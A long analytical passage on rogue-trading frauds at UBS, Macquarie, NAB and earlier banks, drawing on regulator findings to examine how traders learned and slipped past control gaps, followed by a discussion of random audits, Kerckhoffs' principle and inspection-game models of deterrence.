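Steward kept asking about the false ETF trades, for which somebody outside UBS was supposed to pay on the settlement dates. The Reuters journalists Thomasson and Taylor (2011) wrote in *Special Report* that controllers making routine checks had demanded an explanation for positions due to settle on 22 September. According to The Local's *UBS accountant recalls rogue trade panic*, Steward told Adoboli by phone that the bank had a "problem" if the counterparties did not pay. The bank's London finance controller was by then very concerned. Steward also testified that an automatic warning should have alerted the credit risk department to the exposure but had failed to.

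On 14 September Adoboli left the office at about 1.30 p.m., saying he had a doctor's appointment. An hour later he admitted in an email to Steward that the ETF trades were false and that he had lost the money as markets fell in July and early August, according to boerse-express' *Diese E-Mail liess UBS-Milliardenbetrug platzen*. Police arrested him early the next morning.

UBS accurately said in its statement of 18 September that Adoboli had confessed after inquiries from its control staff. The staff had spent weeks asking him about trades that an outside bank could have denied in minutes, but the FSA's notice mentions no call to a supposed counterparty before he confessed. Without the confession, UBS would probably still have found the loss within days, when payments failed to arrive, unless he had managed to replace the trades with later ones.

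An earlier call would have saved most of the money. The judge said that Adoboli's trading before the huge positions of 2011 had caused no provable loss, and even in June 2011 the worst of the market fall was still to come.

In November 2012 the jury convicted Adoboli on two counts of fraud by abuse of position and acquitted him on four of false accounting. The judge sentenced him to seven years in prison. Adoboli had told the jury that senior managers knew what he was doing and encouraged him to take risks. Some managers clearly knew that he broke his limits. But Hughes, who had no obvious reason to protect them, believed that none of the desk's managers knew about the hidden profits.

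### Learning from a report that traders can also read

UBS's risk staff had a database of case studies of failures at other banks, including Barings and Société Générale, according to Euromoney's *UBS’s operational risk management unit used rogue trader loss events data*. Any trader at UBS could also have read Société Générale's report. Nothing in the FSA's notice or the judge's remarks suggests that Adoboli did, and after two years in the back office he may not have needed to.

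How much a trader gains from such a report depends on how his own bank responds. If he reads that another bank confirmed some trades only shortly before they started, he knows to look for a similar delay at his own bank. This won't help him much if his bank now calls the other party on the day of every trade, because he can't change the answer, but it will help a lot if the new check depends on a fixed date or size that he can find out. A bank that reads about another's losses should therefore prefer fixes that would still work if its traders had read the same report.

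The bank can also learn whether its own checks work, which no outside report contains. In October 2008 the FSA published further advice based on what London banks had found when they examined themselves. *FSA market watch letter focuses on market abuse controls* lists some of this advice, including regular fraud testing, daily rather than monthly checks, and investigation of large gaps between the value of positions and the margin payments on them. UBS's balance sheet check was still monthly in 2011, and the CHF 209 million break stayed open for most of August.

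Fraud testing might have helped most. Managers could have had someone enter a harmless false trade, then watched to see who questioned it. At UBS in the summer of 2011, such a test would probably have revealed that the reports were going to the wrong person and that staff were accepting traders' explanations without checking them. A false entry can confuse real accounts, and staff may resent being tricked. Still, a few test trades could have shown, with little effort, that the portal and the training had not solved the problems the 2010 follow-up credited them with solving.

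UBS also had lessons to learn from its own business, so the difficulty of learning from a foreign competitor does not fully explain the failure. In 2009 the FSA fined UBS £8 million over its London wealth management business, where the regulator had found poor supervision, too little challenge to employees and a weak response to warning signs. The FSA expected the bank to consider whether other divisions had the same faults, and later concluded that UBS had not done so properly.

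These cases may also give too gloomy a picture of what banks learn. Other banks read about Kerviel, and some may have stopped a trader early because of it, but a small loss caught in its first week seldom leads to a public report. Even at UBS, the auditors were making progress. In July 2011 they found that managers had not agreed who should check whether the portal's alerts were complete, and they rated this a significant problem. They set a deadline of 31 December, but Adoboli confessed three and a half months before then. Macquarie would also later have repairs it had started but not finished.

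## Macquarie: a trader who was told the threshold

Travis Klein learned how his bank checked his trading by talking to the people who checked it. He traded metals, coal and freight derivatives in London for Macquarie, an Australian group and the largest bank in commodities markets, according to *Macquarie fined by UK after metals trader books false trades*. Between June 2020 and February 2022 he recorded 426 fictitious trades to hide his losses, and closing his positions cost Macquarie about $57.8 million. The loss was much smaller than those at Société Générale and UBS, but the public record is unusually precise about what Klein knew and when he learned it.

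Most of that record is in two notices that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued in November 2024, one about the bank and one about Klein. The main facts are not in dispute, because the bank and Klein both settled with the regulator and Klein admitted acting dishonestly. His own account is almost the only evidence of his motives.

Klein joined Macquarie as a graduate in 2017 and spent his whole time there on the trading desk. Unlike Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli, he had no middle- or back-office experience to draw on.

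### Two conversations in June 2020

In June 2020 Klein's freight book was losing money. His supervisors told him to reduce its risk and take on nothing new for two weeks, which the desk called being "benched". Few people were trading freight, and he decided he could not exit his positions within days, though he later accepted that he could have done so within weeks. He entered false trades that made the risk look lower. He told the FCA that he felt he could not disappoint his supervisors and had expected the deception to last a day.

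On 3 June he had asked product control how large a discrepancy had to be before the team would query it, and was told $50,000. On 16 June, the day before the period of false trading began, a member of the operations staff told him in a chat that he could avoid breaks in the daily reconciliation by entering a trade with a future clearing date if he knew it would reach the exchange later.

Both conversations would have sounded normal, because a trader who often corrects his entries has a reason to ask which corrections need explaining, and operations staff have a reason to prevent pointless breaks. The FCA does not say that Klein was planning a fraud on 3 June, and if his story of a one-day mistake is true, he wasn't. But the answers were just as useful to him two weeks later, when he had something to hide. Watching for suspicious questions could not have protected Macquarie, because the questions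 may have been innocent when he asked them.

### Why the $50,000 threshold stopped working

At the end of each day, traders sent product control an estimate of their profit, and the team compared it with its own figure. The team also had to ask about backdated trades, which carry an earlier date and so can change profits the bank has already reported. But it only had to do this when the net effect on profit was more than $50,000, so large changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

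Suppose a trader backdates two false trades, one adding $900,000 to his profit and the other subtracting $870,000. The net change is $30,000, so the procedure requires no explanation, even though the two entries total $1.77 million. Unless he knows the threshold, he has to guess how closely the entries must cancel, and if he guesses wrong, he will be asked to explain the change. According to the FCA, Klein used offsetting fictitious trades to keep his desk below the $50,000 threshold.

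Macquarie could have lowered the threshold, but a trader who learned the new number could have adjusted to it, and staff would have had to check many more honest corrections. A limit on gross amounts would have been better, though Klein could still have split a large change into small ones over several days. If staff had also checked some small changes at random, he would not have known which entries would escape review.

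Thresholds like this are ordinary practice. CEBS, the EU's committee of banking supervisors, told banks in its *Feedback statement on the consultation paper on the management of operational risks* (2010) that they could focus on large amounts when analysing profits and did not need to analyse smaller ones.

The threshold explains only part of Klein's success, because he sometimes went far above it. On 1 September 2021 he discussed a difference of $700,000 with product control and asked the team to email him for approval without copying anyone in. On 23 November he cancelled a number of fictitious trades and entered 23 new ones, which produced more than $50 million of backdated changes, a thousand times the threshold. He contacted product control first and blamed an error in the close-out date. He also asked the team to leave $579,000 out of the day's result, claiming he had entered "the wrong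 price" on a trade. After that adjustment, his profit estimate of $272,000 matched the team's figure, and nobody asked for more detail.

The FCA found that Klein usually approached junior controllers one at a time. He gave them his estimate, asked for a breakdown of their figures, and briefly explained any backdated trades. Sometimes he and the controller then agreed on an email to the wider team that confirmed the adjustment but left out their discussion. The comparison was supposed to test his estimate against a separate calculation, but it could not do that well if he saw the calculation while he could still explain away the difference.

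### Two checks with the same gap

Macquarie's daily reconciliation should have been its best protection. Operations staff compared the trades in the bank's own system, which traders could edit directly, with data straight from the exchanges. The exchanges had no record of the fictitious trades, so each one should have appeared as a break, or unmatched trade.

At first, for about six weeks, Klein entered false trades, left them open for several days and then cancelled them, and operations staff kept asking him about the resulting reconciliation breaks. The FCA counts 22 such trades. From late July 2020 he gave his false trades a clearing date at least one day ahead and kept moving the date forward. The reconciliation left out exchange-cleared trades with future clearing dates, and Macquarie had no other process for validating them. Klein hid 420 trades this way, including 16 of the original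 22.

The exclusion probably seemed harmless, because even a real trade produces a break until it reaches the exchange. But the bank could have kept such trades on a separate list and asked about any whose clearing date kept moving.

Every date change counted as a cancelled, amended or backdated trade, and desk supervisors received a weekly email about these. The attached spreadsheet had thousands of lines, too many to review, so they relied on a summary table at the top of the email. Until May 2021 the summary left out exchange-cleared futures. After that the spreadsheet included them, but a rule automatically marked them as explained, so the summary still did not highlight them. The reasoning was that the daily reconciliation already covered these trades.

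Klein's trades were therefore missing from the reconciliation because of their clearing dates, which kept them out of the summary too. Each exclusion looks reasonable on its own. To find the gap, someone had to ask the operations staff exactly which futures trades they compared with the exchange's data.

In June 2020, Macquarie set up a committee to oversee the reporting of cancelled and amended trades. The committee was supposed to meet every quarter but did not do so regularly. In November 2020, it provisionally approved the rules for the report, including the treatment of futures, while its questions about the reconciliation were still unanswered.

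As a result, nobody noticed how many of the changes were Klein's. Between June 2020 and December 2021 he was responsible for 9,269 of the 13,311 cancelled, amended and backdated trades on his desk, or 70 per cent. Some came from his legitimate trading, and the figure covers 19 months, so a supervisor looking at a single week would have had less evidence. Still, he averaged nearly 500 a month, and a count by trader, which the summary did not include, would have shown that he had far more of these trades than his colleagues.

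The FSA had already suggested in 2008, after the Kerviel case, that senior managers should hear about any trader with a high number of cancelled and amended trades, according to Finextra's *FSA warns on rogue trader risks*. Unlike UBS, Macquarie sent its report to the desk's actual supervisors, but the part they read left out the important trades.

Regulators had also warned about gaps between checks. In March 2008, the FSA advised firms to design reconciliations to prevent such gaps, according to Mondaq's *Rogue trading tips to tighten up your systems and controls*. CEBS blamed some of the weaknesses in earlier rogue trading cases on how banks had split up their control functions.

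A harmless test trade with a future clearing date, like the tests that might have helped UBS, could have revealed the gap. CEBS had said it did not intend to ask banks for such tests regularly, but one might have been enough here because the gap was in the design of the checks and present every day.

### Broker quotes that passed through Klein

Klein also interfered with the prices that Macquarie used to value his positions. Some valuations needed volatility curves, which estimate how much a price will vary over different periods. Brokers supplied the estimates, and the bank's policy required its valuation team to either get them independently or test any that came from traders. But some members of the team took quotes from Klein without verifying them. Allfirst had made much the same mistake with its exchange rates.

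He sent the valuation team 73 quotes between June 2020 and January 2022, and the FCA found that he had falsified at least 46, or 63 per cent. He changed the numbers, and sometimes also changed the date of the quote or deleted whole months of data. In December 2020, for example, he received a broker's email about freight rates and the next day sent the team a version with false figures in every category. The team could have discovered this by asking the broker for a copy.

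The false quotes cost Macquarie much less than the hidden positions. When the bank closed Klein's book, the differences between some of its recorded values and real market prices came to $1.3 million. The quotes may still have helped him keep going, because they made his positions look more profitable during the months when other staff were asking about his trades.

### What staff noticed

Klein's colleagues noticed parts of the fraud several times.

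| Date | Who noticed | What they noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Operations staff | Several trades had no matching exchange entry for days | They discussed it with a supervisor and the division's managers, but nobody resolved it |
| 5 August 2020 | Operations staff | A trade seemed to be missing from the exchange | They asked Klein to confirm it and requested a follow-up with the broker |
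| 3 May 2021 | A supervisor | Klein had closed a trade, reopened it the next day and given it a future date | Klein said he had cleared it from the reconciliation report |
| 11 November 2021 | At least one operations employee | Klein was giving certain trades future clearing dates | He continued for three more months |
| 23 November 2021 | Product control | More than $50 million of backdated changes | The team accepted that he had made an error |

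The August 2020 alert identified the right problem, that the exchange apparently had no record of the trade. But staff raised it with Klein. When they followed up on a trade that kept appearing in the reconciliation, he would eventually cancel it, and the cancellation ended the inquiry, as it had at Société Générale.

His answer in May 2021 is more surprising because it described what he was doing almost accurately. But an honest trader tidying up a late entry might have said the same thing, and the supervisor may have understood it that way.

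By late November, operations staff knew about the future clearing dates and product control knew about the enormous backdated changes. Together, these facts would have been much harder to explain as carelessness. The FMSB, which writes guidance for wholesale markets, now asks firms in an industry standard to consider how such warning signs might combine, according to The Full FX's *FMSB Issues Good Practice Statement on Unauthorised Trading*. Macquarie would not strictly have needed to combine them, because the exchange data alone could have settled whether the trades existed.

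### A repair project that stalled

Macquarie knew about many of these weaknesses before Klein entered any false trades. Two outside reviews, which ended in December 2019 and January 2020, raised problems with its controls on unauthorised trading. In February 2020 its internal auditors found gaps in the reporting of cancelled and amended trades, including that supervisors were given no analysis of trends. The bank had also identified the design problems in its reconciliation, including the exclusion of future clearing dates.

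Macquarie set up Project Papa in 2020 to carry out the recommendations. The FCA says it failed for fairly mundane reasons. The project was highly complex but had few dedicated staff, too narrow a range of skills and little formal project management. Nobody had clearly defined its main objective, who could take decisions, or when to refer a problem upwards. As a result, the bank did not prioritise the work that mattered for catching Klein.

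The people who should have noticed the lack of progress lacked clear information about it. Internal audit had no clear method for monitoring the project and did not begin a formal review until September 2021. It reported in January 2022, about a month before the bank caught Klein. Macquarie's regular self-assessment of its risks had also recorded weaknesses in the relevant checks, but the entries grouped several controls together and gave little detail, so it was hard to tell how serious each weakness was.

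Nothing in the notices suggests that Klein had read the reviews. He learned about the gap in the reconciliation from a colleague's helpful suggestion, some months after the bank's own examinations had found it. A bank that leaves a known weakness open is therefore relying on its traders not to hear about it during ordinary work, even though they talk every day to the people who run the checks.

The FCA thinks Macquarie would probably have caught Klein much earlier if it had finished the work. This is convincing for the missing trend analysis, since he accounted for such a large share of the desk's changes. But better reports alone might not have been enough, because staff who accepted a brief excuse for $50 million of backdated changes could have accepted another for thousands of amended dates.

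### The limit report that exposed him

On 23 February 2022, a routine risk report showed that one of Klein's trades had caused a limit breach. He had closed a fictitious trade and reopened it later the same day. While it was closed, it could not offset his real position, which probably explains the breach. Staff raised the matter with managers that day, and supervisors confronted Klein the next day. He admitted what he had done and resigned immediately. Macquarie closed his positions on 24 and 25 February.

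The limit report seems to have exposed Klein's fictitious trades because his false records were briefly inconsistent, though it was not designed to find such trades. The FCA lists three checks that he deliberately got round, and this report is not one of them. He may have paid less attention to it, or made a mistake after 20 months of changing dates.

Managers' response also mattered. In May 2021, a supervisor saw a similar pattern and asked Klein about a trade he had closed and reopened, but dropped the matter after Klein explained it. This time the same kind of entry had broken a limit, and managers questioned him in person within a day.

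Macquarie (2024) said publicly that it had detected the trading itself, reported it to regulators and since improved its controls. It called the trading "isolated to one individual" and the incident "not financially material to Macquarie Group". The FCA agreed that the bank had cooperated well and that clients and the market had not suffered. But the weak checks covered the whole metals and bulks desk, so other traders could have used the same gaps. Macquarie's statement also leaves out the earlier warnings. The FCA's press release, *MBL fined £13m for serious control failures*, says that Macquarie knew of some of the weaknesses and failed to make effective and timely plans to fix them.

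The FCA banned Klein from the industry and would have fined him £72,600 if he had been able to pay. It fined the bank £13 million, after doubling its initial figure to deter other firms. One concern was that a small penalty might lead firms to think properly staffed repair programmes were unimportant.

After the discovery, Macquarie introduced monitoring specifically for future clearing dates, cut the risk limits for the assets involved, and again told its valuation team to get quotes directly from brokers. The committee on cancelled and amended trades reconvened in March 2022. Several senior employees lost part of their profit share.

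In May 2025 ASIC, the Australian securities regulator, put extra conditions on the bank's licence over unrelated failures, including the misreporting of more than 375,000 derivative transactions. It named the bank's "incomplete understanding of its own processes and controls" as one of the causes. These failures do not show that the repairs in London were inadequate, but this time the regulator required an independent expert to examine the repair plan. In October, ASIC (2025) reported that the expert had found four deficiencies in the plan and that Macquarie had agreed to carry out all of the recommendations.

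## What the traders knew, what failed and what exposed them

People usually explain losses like Macquarie's in one of two ways. Either staff applied sound controls badly, or the controls were fixed and predictable, so they would fail against anyone who knew them even if staff applied them well. The first problem calls for better training and supervision, and the second for different checks. In a seventh case, from Australia, the traders worked as a group and their colleagues reported them, which makes it useful for comparison.

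### Four traders at National Australia Bank

In January 2004 National Australia Bank (NAB) announced that it had lost A$360 million through unauthorised trading in currency options. Its *Annual Financial Report 2004* attributes A$185 million to fictitious trades and A$175 million to a revaluation of the options. The report also summarises two investigations, by PwC and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), the banking regulator.

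PwC found that the four traders had been altering trade records to smooth their results since September 2001, according to Finextra's *NAB purges staff as PwC rogue trading report slams systems and culture*. They did this much more from October 2003, when they realised that the back office had stopped checking internal trades. They also interfered with the prices used to value their options. FX Markets' *NAB "collusive broker" speculation grows* reports that at least two of them emailed lists of rates they had drawn up to outside parties, and that both investigations pointed to collusion by the outsiders who supplied rates to the bank.

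Managers had plenty of warning. VOA's *National Australia Bank Comes Under Heavy Criticism* reported that APRA's chairman, John Laker, said the regulator had tried to warn NAB's chairman about the bank's risk controls in January 2003. When internal auditors asked about the options desk, they were told its traders were "untouchable", according to Lawyers Weekly.

Several junior employees finally reported the losses, including Dennis Gentilin, a 29-year-old trader in London. He had started on the Melbourne desk, where the hierarchy made it hard for junior staff to speak up, as Christopher Niesche wrote after interviewing him. Gentilin had already told a senior manager about the smoothing, who brushed him off, according to *The whistleblower who saved a bank*, a blog post by the vendor Speeki.

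### The cases compared

| Trader and bank | What he knew and how he learned it | Check that failed | Concealment | Loss | What exposed him |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeson, Barings | How Singapore kept its books; he ran the back office and had been a settlement clerk | London sent margin money without matching it to trades | About 2½ years | £927 million | Questions about unreconciled margin, as his losses outgrew the bank's capital |
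| Iguchi, Daiwa | Who received the custody statements; he headed that department | Nobody else asked the outside custodian what it held | 11 years | $1.1 billion | His own letter to the bank's president |
| Rusnak, Allfirst | Which trades staff would not confirm; he had talked them out of it | Confirmation of currency options | About 5 years | $691.2 million | Telephone calls to the supposed counterparties |
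| Kerviel, Société Générale | When each check took place; he had worked in the middle office | Confirmation and reconciliation, which often came after he had cancelled the trades | 2½ years | €4.9 billion | A capital calculation based on an older copy of the data, then a call to a supposed counterparty |
| Adoboli, UBS | How staff dealt with breaks; probably from two years in the back office and later from trading | Confirmation of later-settling trades, and investigation of breaks | 2¾ years | $2.3 billion | An accountant's questions as settlement dates approached, then his confession |
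| Klein, Macquarie | The $50,000 threshold and the effect of a future clearing date; colleagues told him | Reconciliation with exchange data, which left out trades with future clearing dates | 20 months | $57.8 million | A routine limit report |
| Four traders, NAB | That the back office had stopped checking internal trades; they realised this while trading | Checks on internal trades and on option prices | 2⅓ years | A$360 million | Reports by junior colleagues |

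Leeson, Iguchi, Kerviel and Adoboli had all done administrative or control work before they became traders. Rusnak, Klein and the NAB traders seem to have learned what mattered while working at the trading desk, through arguments, questions and noticing what staff no longer asked. A ban on hiring traders from the back office would not have helped in those three cases, and would have kept out many honest traders who understand how a trade settles.

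Traders may also learn about gaps in controls by reading about an earlier fraud. *Essays on rogue traders and collusive rogue trading*, Hagen Rafeld's doctoral dissertation, says that Adoboli "cloned" Kerviel's fraud. The methods were alike, but Adoboli could easily have found the same gap on his own.

The length of the concealment is a poor guide to the size of the loss. Iguchi hid his losses for 11 years and lost about a sixth of what Kerviel did. In several cases, most of the loss came near the end. Kerviel built his last position in two and a half weeks, and UBS's loss came from three months of trading. NAB's traders had been altering records since September 2001, but the losses grew significantly between September 2003 and January 2004, according to the PwC findings that National Australia Bank published. All three banks would probably have saved most of the money if they had found the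 fraud even a few months earlier.

### Poor application or poor design

One way to separate the two explanations is to ask whether a diligent employee who followed the bank's procedures would have caught the trader.

Allfirst would clearly have exposed Rusnak if it had followed its policy of confirming every trade. Within a week of the first calls to Asia, Allfirst's treasurer knew that Rusnak's options were false. UBS also had the right check in its procedures but did not carry it out for trades that settled later. The Treasurer (2004), a trade magazine, blamed the losses at both Allfirst and NAB largely on a failure of basic controls, and noted that NAB had an extensive risk management hierarchy.

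Société Générale and Macquarie are the clearest cases of poorly designed controls, because a diligent employee at either could have followed the procedures and missed most of the false trades. Société Générale's control staff mostly did follow the procedures, and Macquarie's reconciliation rules excluded most of Klein's false trades.

Barings and Daiwa fit neither explanation well. As far as the public record shows, neither bank had made anyone outside the trader's office responsible for comparing his records with the exchange's or the custodian's. The check that would have caught him was missing, which is a design failure but has little to do with predictability.

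NAB had both problems. Its auditor, KPMG, reported deficiencies in the design of the controls as well as failures in their operation, according to National Australia Bank. The evidence of poor application is substantial:

- The bank had limits and supervision intended to prevent positions of this size, as Dellaportas, Cooper and Braica (2007), in *Leadership, Culture and Employee Deceit*, point out.
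- PwC blamed inadequate supervision by managers as well as weak risk controls, according to *NAB publishes report on options losses*.
- Executive risk committees missed the early signs of trouble despite regular reports of limit breaches, according to Lawyers Weekly.
- The bank's risk system produced warnings, but APRA found that complacent line managers had ignored them, according to *NAB releases Apra report*.

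But more diligent managers would still have had poor tools. The traders exploited a gap in the options system's processing times that the bank closed only after the losses. Finance Train's *Case Study*, a summary of PwC's findings, says the daily profit and loss check was of little use because the front and back offices used different systems, whose figures differed widely anyway. Finextra's *NAB ordered to urgently review IT systems* reported that NAB could not produce any documents about upgrades to the options system since its installation in 2000. The traders used the system every day and may have understood its weaknesses better than the people responsible for it.

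Catherine Walter, a NAB director, told the board in March 2004 that it could not present PwC's report as independent, in a letter that the Parliament of Australia published. PwC's chief executive replied that APRA's separate inquiry had substantiated PwC's findings, according to East & Partners' *PwC boss lays down the law to Walters* (2004). Walter had a fair point about a bank paying for its own investigation, but APRA found similar problems with supervision, risk controls and culture.

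Some controls worked even though the traders could predict them, so the design explanation goes too far if it means that every predictable control fails. Rusnak knew that the bank's policy required confirmation, but the calls still exposed him because he could not answer the telephone for a bank in Asia. Leeson knew that the exchange would demand margin and still had to find the cash. Knowing about a check in advance helped a trader when he could move a false entry out of its reach, as Kerviel did by cancelling trades and Klein did by changing dates. It also helped when he could tamper with the reply, as prosecutors said Rusnak did with his rented mailbox.

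Even the two cases that best show poorly designed controls also involved some poor application of them. Staff at both banks questioned some of the false entries and then accepted the traders' explanations. Société Générale's procedures often allowed this, so carelessness doesn't fully explain what happened there.

The cases support a narrower claim than either explanation. Traders who knew the checks could hide false entries from some of them, but other checks found the entries. At most of these banks, asking an outside party whether the trades existed would then have exposed the trader.

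### Knowledge and the other causes

Weak supervision, high reported profits and fast growth could also explain why these frauds lasted. All seven banks had weak supervision, so comparing them does not help much. It is more useful to look for moments when one cause changed at a bank and the others stayed roughly the same.

Klein's case is the clearest example. Operations staff kept asking about his false trades until he began using future clearing dates. His supervisors and controls stayed the same, so the change must have come mostly from what he had learned.

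The change at NAB in October 2003 looks similar. The bank's chief financial officer said that the vast majority of the fictitious trades came after that date, according to *NAB scandal highlights op risks in trading, yet again*. But the desk also increased its exposure to the US dollar in late 2003 and lost heavily when the dollar fell, according to The Irish Times' *NAB traders exploited loopholes*. The traders therefore had more to hide at about the time they learned that nobody was checking. Their knowledge probably made the concealment easier, but we can't attribute the whole increase to it.

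At Société Générale, supervision seems to have affected the size of Kerviel's bets more than his knowledge of the controls did. His hidden positions grew from about €140 million in August 2006 to €5.5 billion in March 2007, and his manager resigned during that period. Kerviel had left the middle office two years earlier, and there is no sign that he learned anything important about the controls while his positions grew. He may just have been growing bolder, but the timing suggests that even a fairly lax manager had restrained him.

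High reported profits made managers reluctant to question Leeson, whose arbitrage supposedly produced more than half of Barings' derivatives revenue. PwC found that the NAB traders had also made their results look better than they were, hiding losses and protecting their bonuses. But a fraud can last without impressive profits. Klein was losing money when he started, and his supervisors had just told him to stop taking new risks.

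Fast growth is a weaker explanation. Trading volumes at Société Générale doubled in a year while the middle office was short of staff, which probably made people quicker to accept excuses. At UBS, managers expected higher revenue after the desk moved and its limits rose, so a suspicious increase looked partly normal. Growth seems unlikely to account for 11 years of forged statements at Daiwa.

### When colleagues know

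*Whale Watching on the Trading Floor* (Rafeld, Fritz-Morgenthal and Posch, 2019) calls NAB's case "collusive rogue trading", in which traders, supervisors or executives act together without authority. Collusion weakens several of the checks that work on a single trader. Mandatory leave works when the stand-in does not know which trades to hide, but at NAB another member of the group could have covered for an absent one. An outside price is also a weak check if the outsider gets it from the trader.

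Supervision also suffers when the supervisor takes part. Luke Duffy, one of the four, headed the desk. NZ Herald's *NAB traders found guilty in Australian forex trial* reported that two of the others, David Bullen and Vince Ficarra, told the court they had thought the manipulation was common practice and had acted under instructions. The court still convicted them. Money Management's *NAB rogue traders jailed* reported that Bullen had also influenced other dealers to process fictitious trades.

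But a group also has more people who might talk and more colleagues who might overhear. Junior staff reported the NAB traders after the bank's limits, auditors and risk managers had failed to stop them. A colleague nearby can understand why a false entry was made, which a reconciliation cannot show.

Colleagues are an unreliable check, though. Gentilin's earlier complaint had achieved nothing, and the concealment at NAB lasted about as long as Kerviel's. At UBS, John Hughes knew about Adoboli's hidden profits for almost eight months and said nothing, partly because he was using them himself. Back-office staff at Allfirst complained about Rusnak for years, but mostly about his behaviour, and their managers did little. Reports by colleagues seem to work when the colleague has not benefited and can reach somebody willing to act. After the losses, APRA told NAB's board to develop policies that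 supported whistle-blowing and to review how it paid its staff.

### The frauds that nobody hears about

All seven frauds were discovered, and most were very large, so they reveal almost nothing about traders whom the same checks deterred or stopped in the first week.

Suppose 200 traders try to hide a loss, and a check catches 190 of them within days. The other ten continue until their losses are large enough for a public report. If a worse check had caught only 100, there would be 100 such reports. In both cases, every trader in the reports got past the check, so a reader could not tell from their stories whether it caught 95 per cent of traders or half of them. The number of reports would be a clue only if the reader knew how many traders had tried.

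A fraud that stays hidden for a long time can also make a check look worse than it is. If a bank had a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden fraud each month, about 1 per cent of frauds would still last 20 months, as Klein's did, so a few cases like his would be unsurprising among several hundred attempts across the industry. But this calculation assumes that each month's chance of discovery is independent of earlier months. Macquarie's reconciliation had the same gap every day, so a trader who exploited it one month would probably do so the next.

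Some of the missing cases have received brief public coverage. The Australian securities regulator banned Jeremy Nambiar, a former trader at the bank Westpac, for eight years after finding that he had entered more than 100 fictitious trades, Finance Magnates reported. Some of them hid a currency loss of just over $1 million. He made about a quarter as many false entries as Klein, but the loss was tiny by comparison. The size of a loss depends heavily on the size of the bets and the market, so it may be a poor measure of how badly the controls failed.

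Kerviel's own case was still small in 2005, when his manager informally reprimanded him. If he had stopped then, the public would probably never have heard of it, and the reprimand would have been a modest success for supervision.

Regulators see more of these events than outsiders do. Laker told a parliamentary committee that for each highly publicised episode there were many more in which APRA had worked quietly (Australian House of Representatives, *Review of the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority*, 2004). He was talking about supervision in general, so his remark can't be used to estimate how many involved hidden trades. Banks have little reason to publish such cases, especially if the loss was small and the trader left quietly.

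The comparison also lacks honest traders who knew the controls just as well. Many people must have moved from the back office to a trading desk, and anyone who trades for long learns which corrections attract questions. None of the 315 other employees whom Société Générale examined had used Kerviel's methods. Knowing the controls may help a dishonest trader go undetected for longer, but these cases can't show that it makes anyone dishonest.

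Hindsight is a further problem, as Rafeld and colleagues acknowledge. An investigator who already knows which trades were false can pick out the alerts that mattered far more easily than staff could at the time. The claim that somebody should have telephoned a counterparty still holds up fairly well, because a call takes little effort and no special insight. The claim that managers should have recognised a pattern in dozens of scattered emails is weaker. The best evidence on how many traders a check deters comes from experiments in which researchers decide who faces an audit.

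## Checks that work on people who know about them: theory and field experiments

In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Cryptographers widely accept this principle because a cipher's design is hard to keep secret for long and slow to replace, while a key is easy to change. Banks have a similar problem, since traders learn the controls and rebuilding them can take years.

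### What an audit has to keep secret

The random choice of what to check and when is the closest thing an audit has to a cryptographic key. A bank can tell its traders that staff will telephone the other party to 5 per cent of all trades, and even what staff will ask. If nobody can predict which trades staff will choose, a trader can't use this knowledge to put a false entry where nobody will look. If today's list leaks, the bank can draw a new one without redesigning the check.

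For this to work, the trader must not be able to influence the choice or react to it in time. Kerviel cancelled false trades before their checks were due, so Société Générale would have had to choose from every trade he had entered, including those he later cancelled. The choice must also be properly random. Auditors who pick whatever is convenient can miss a whole category, as they nearly did with Allfirst's currency options.

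The comparison with ciphers has limits. A good key is practically impossible to guess, whereas a 5 per cent sample has a 95 per cent chance of missing any given false entry. Keeping the sample secret also doesn't help if the inspector picks a false trade but accepts a forged confirmation. Some checks don't depend on secrecy, so a bank that confirms every trade directly with the other party can publish the whole procedure.

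### When announcing the check works better

Sometimes it is better to tell people exactly where the check will be. Lazear (2006) makes this argument about school exams in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, using speeding drivers as a metaphor. Suppose a road has 100 one-mile stretches, each police car can watch one of them, and drivers slow down only if their chance of being caught is at least 10 per cent.

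| Police cars | If their locations are secret | If their locations are public |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% risk everywhere, so nobody slows down | Drivers slow down on 5 stretches |
| 15 | 15% risk everywhere, so everybody slows down | Drivers slow down on 15 stretches |

The police do better by publishing the locations when they have five cars, but much better by keeping them secret when they have 15. Lazear similarly concludes that teachers should tell students who find learning hard exactly what an exam requires, because these students may give up if it could cover anything. More able students learn more when the requirements are vague.

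This can be reconciled with Kerckhoffs. In both columns, drivers can know the number of police cars and the size of the fine, and only the locations correspond to the key. Lazear's argument adds that keeping the locations secret is worthwhile only if the random risk is large enough to change what people do.

In *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) use related reasoning to explain why police sometimes switch between light and very heavy enforcement. Suppose the police can maintain an average risk of being caught of only 5 per cent, but drivers slow down only if the risk is 10 per cent. Spreading the effort evenly then deters nobody. Doubling it on half the days, and letting drivers know, could at least deter speeding on those days.

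Neither idea transfers easily to a bank. Five stretches of road where drivers obey the limit are worth having even if people speed on the other 95, but a trader who wants to hide a loss needs only one place that nobody watches. If he knows where the checks are, he can put all his false entries somewhere else, as Klein did once he knew how to stay below Macquarie's threshold. Announcing exactly what a check covers therefore makes sense for a bank mainly when whatever it leaves out is too small to do much harm, even in large numbers.

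### How often to inspect

A simple model called an inspection game shows how high the random risk has to be. Suppose that a cheat gains g if nobody catches him and loses b if somebody does. The inspector checks a share p of all entries, and when she checks a false one, she recognises it with probability q. The chance of catching a false entry is then p × q, and the cheat's expected result is:

(1 − pq)g − pqb

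Honesty earns him nothing extra, so cheating stops being worthwhile when this expression falls to zero. That happens when pq(g + b) = g, which gives the inspection rate needed to deter him:

p = g / (q(g + b))

The required rates below assume that the loss from being caught is nine times the gain from cheating (g = 1, b = 9).

| Chance that an inspection succeeds (q) | Share of entries to inspect (p) |
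|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% |
| Below 10% | No rate is enough |

In this model, making inspections twice as effective helps as much as doing twice as many. A bank whose staff tend to accept the trader's explanation would therefore gain more from calling the other party to the trade than from adding checks of the same kind.

The other option is a heavier penalty. If the inspector checks everything but only one inspection in 20 catches the cheating, the penalty has to be 19 times the gain to deter it. This assumes that the cheat cares about the penalty and estimates the odds correctly, which is doubtful for a desperate trader. For an AI agent, it is far from clear what a penalty would mean.

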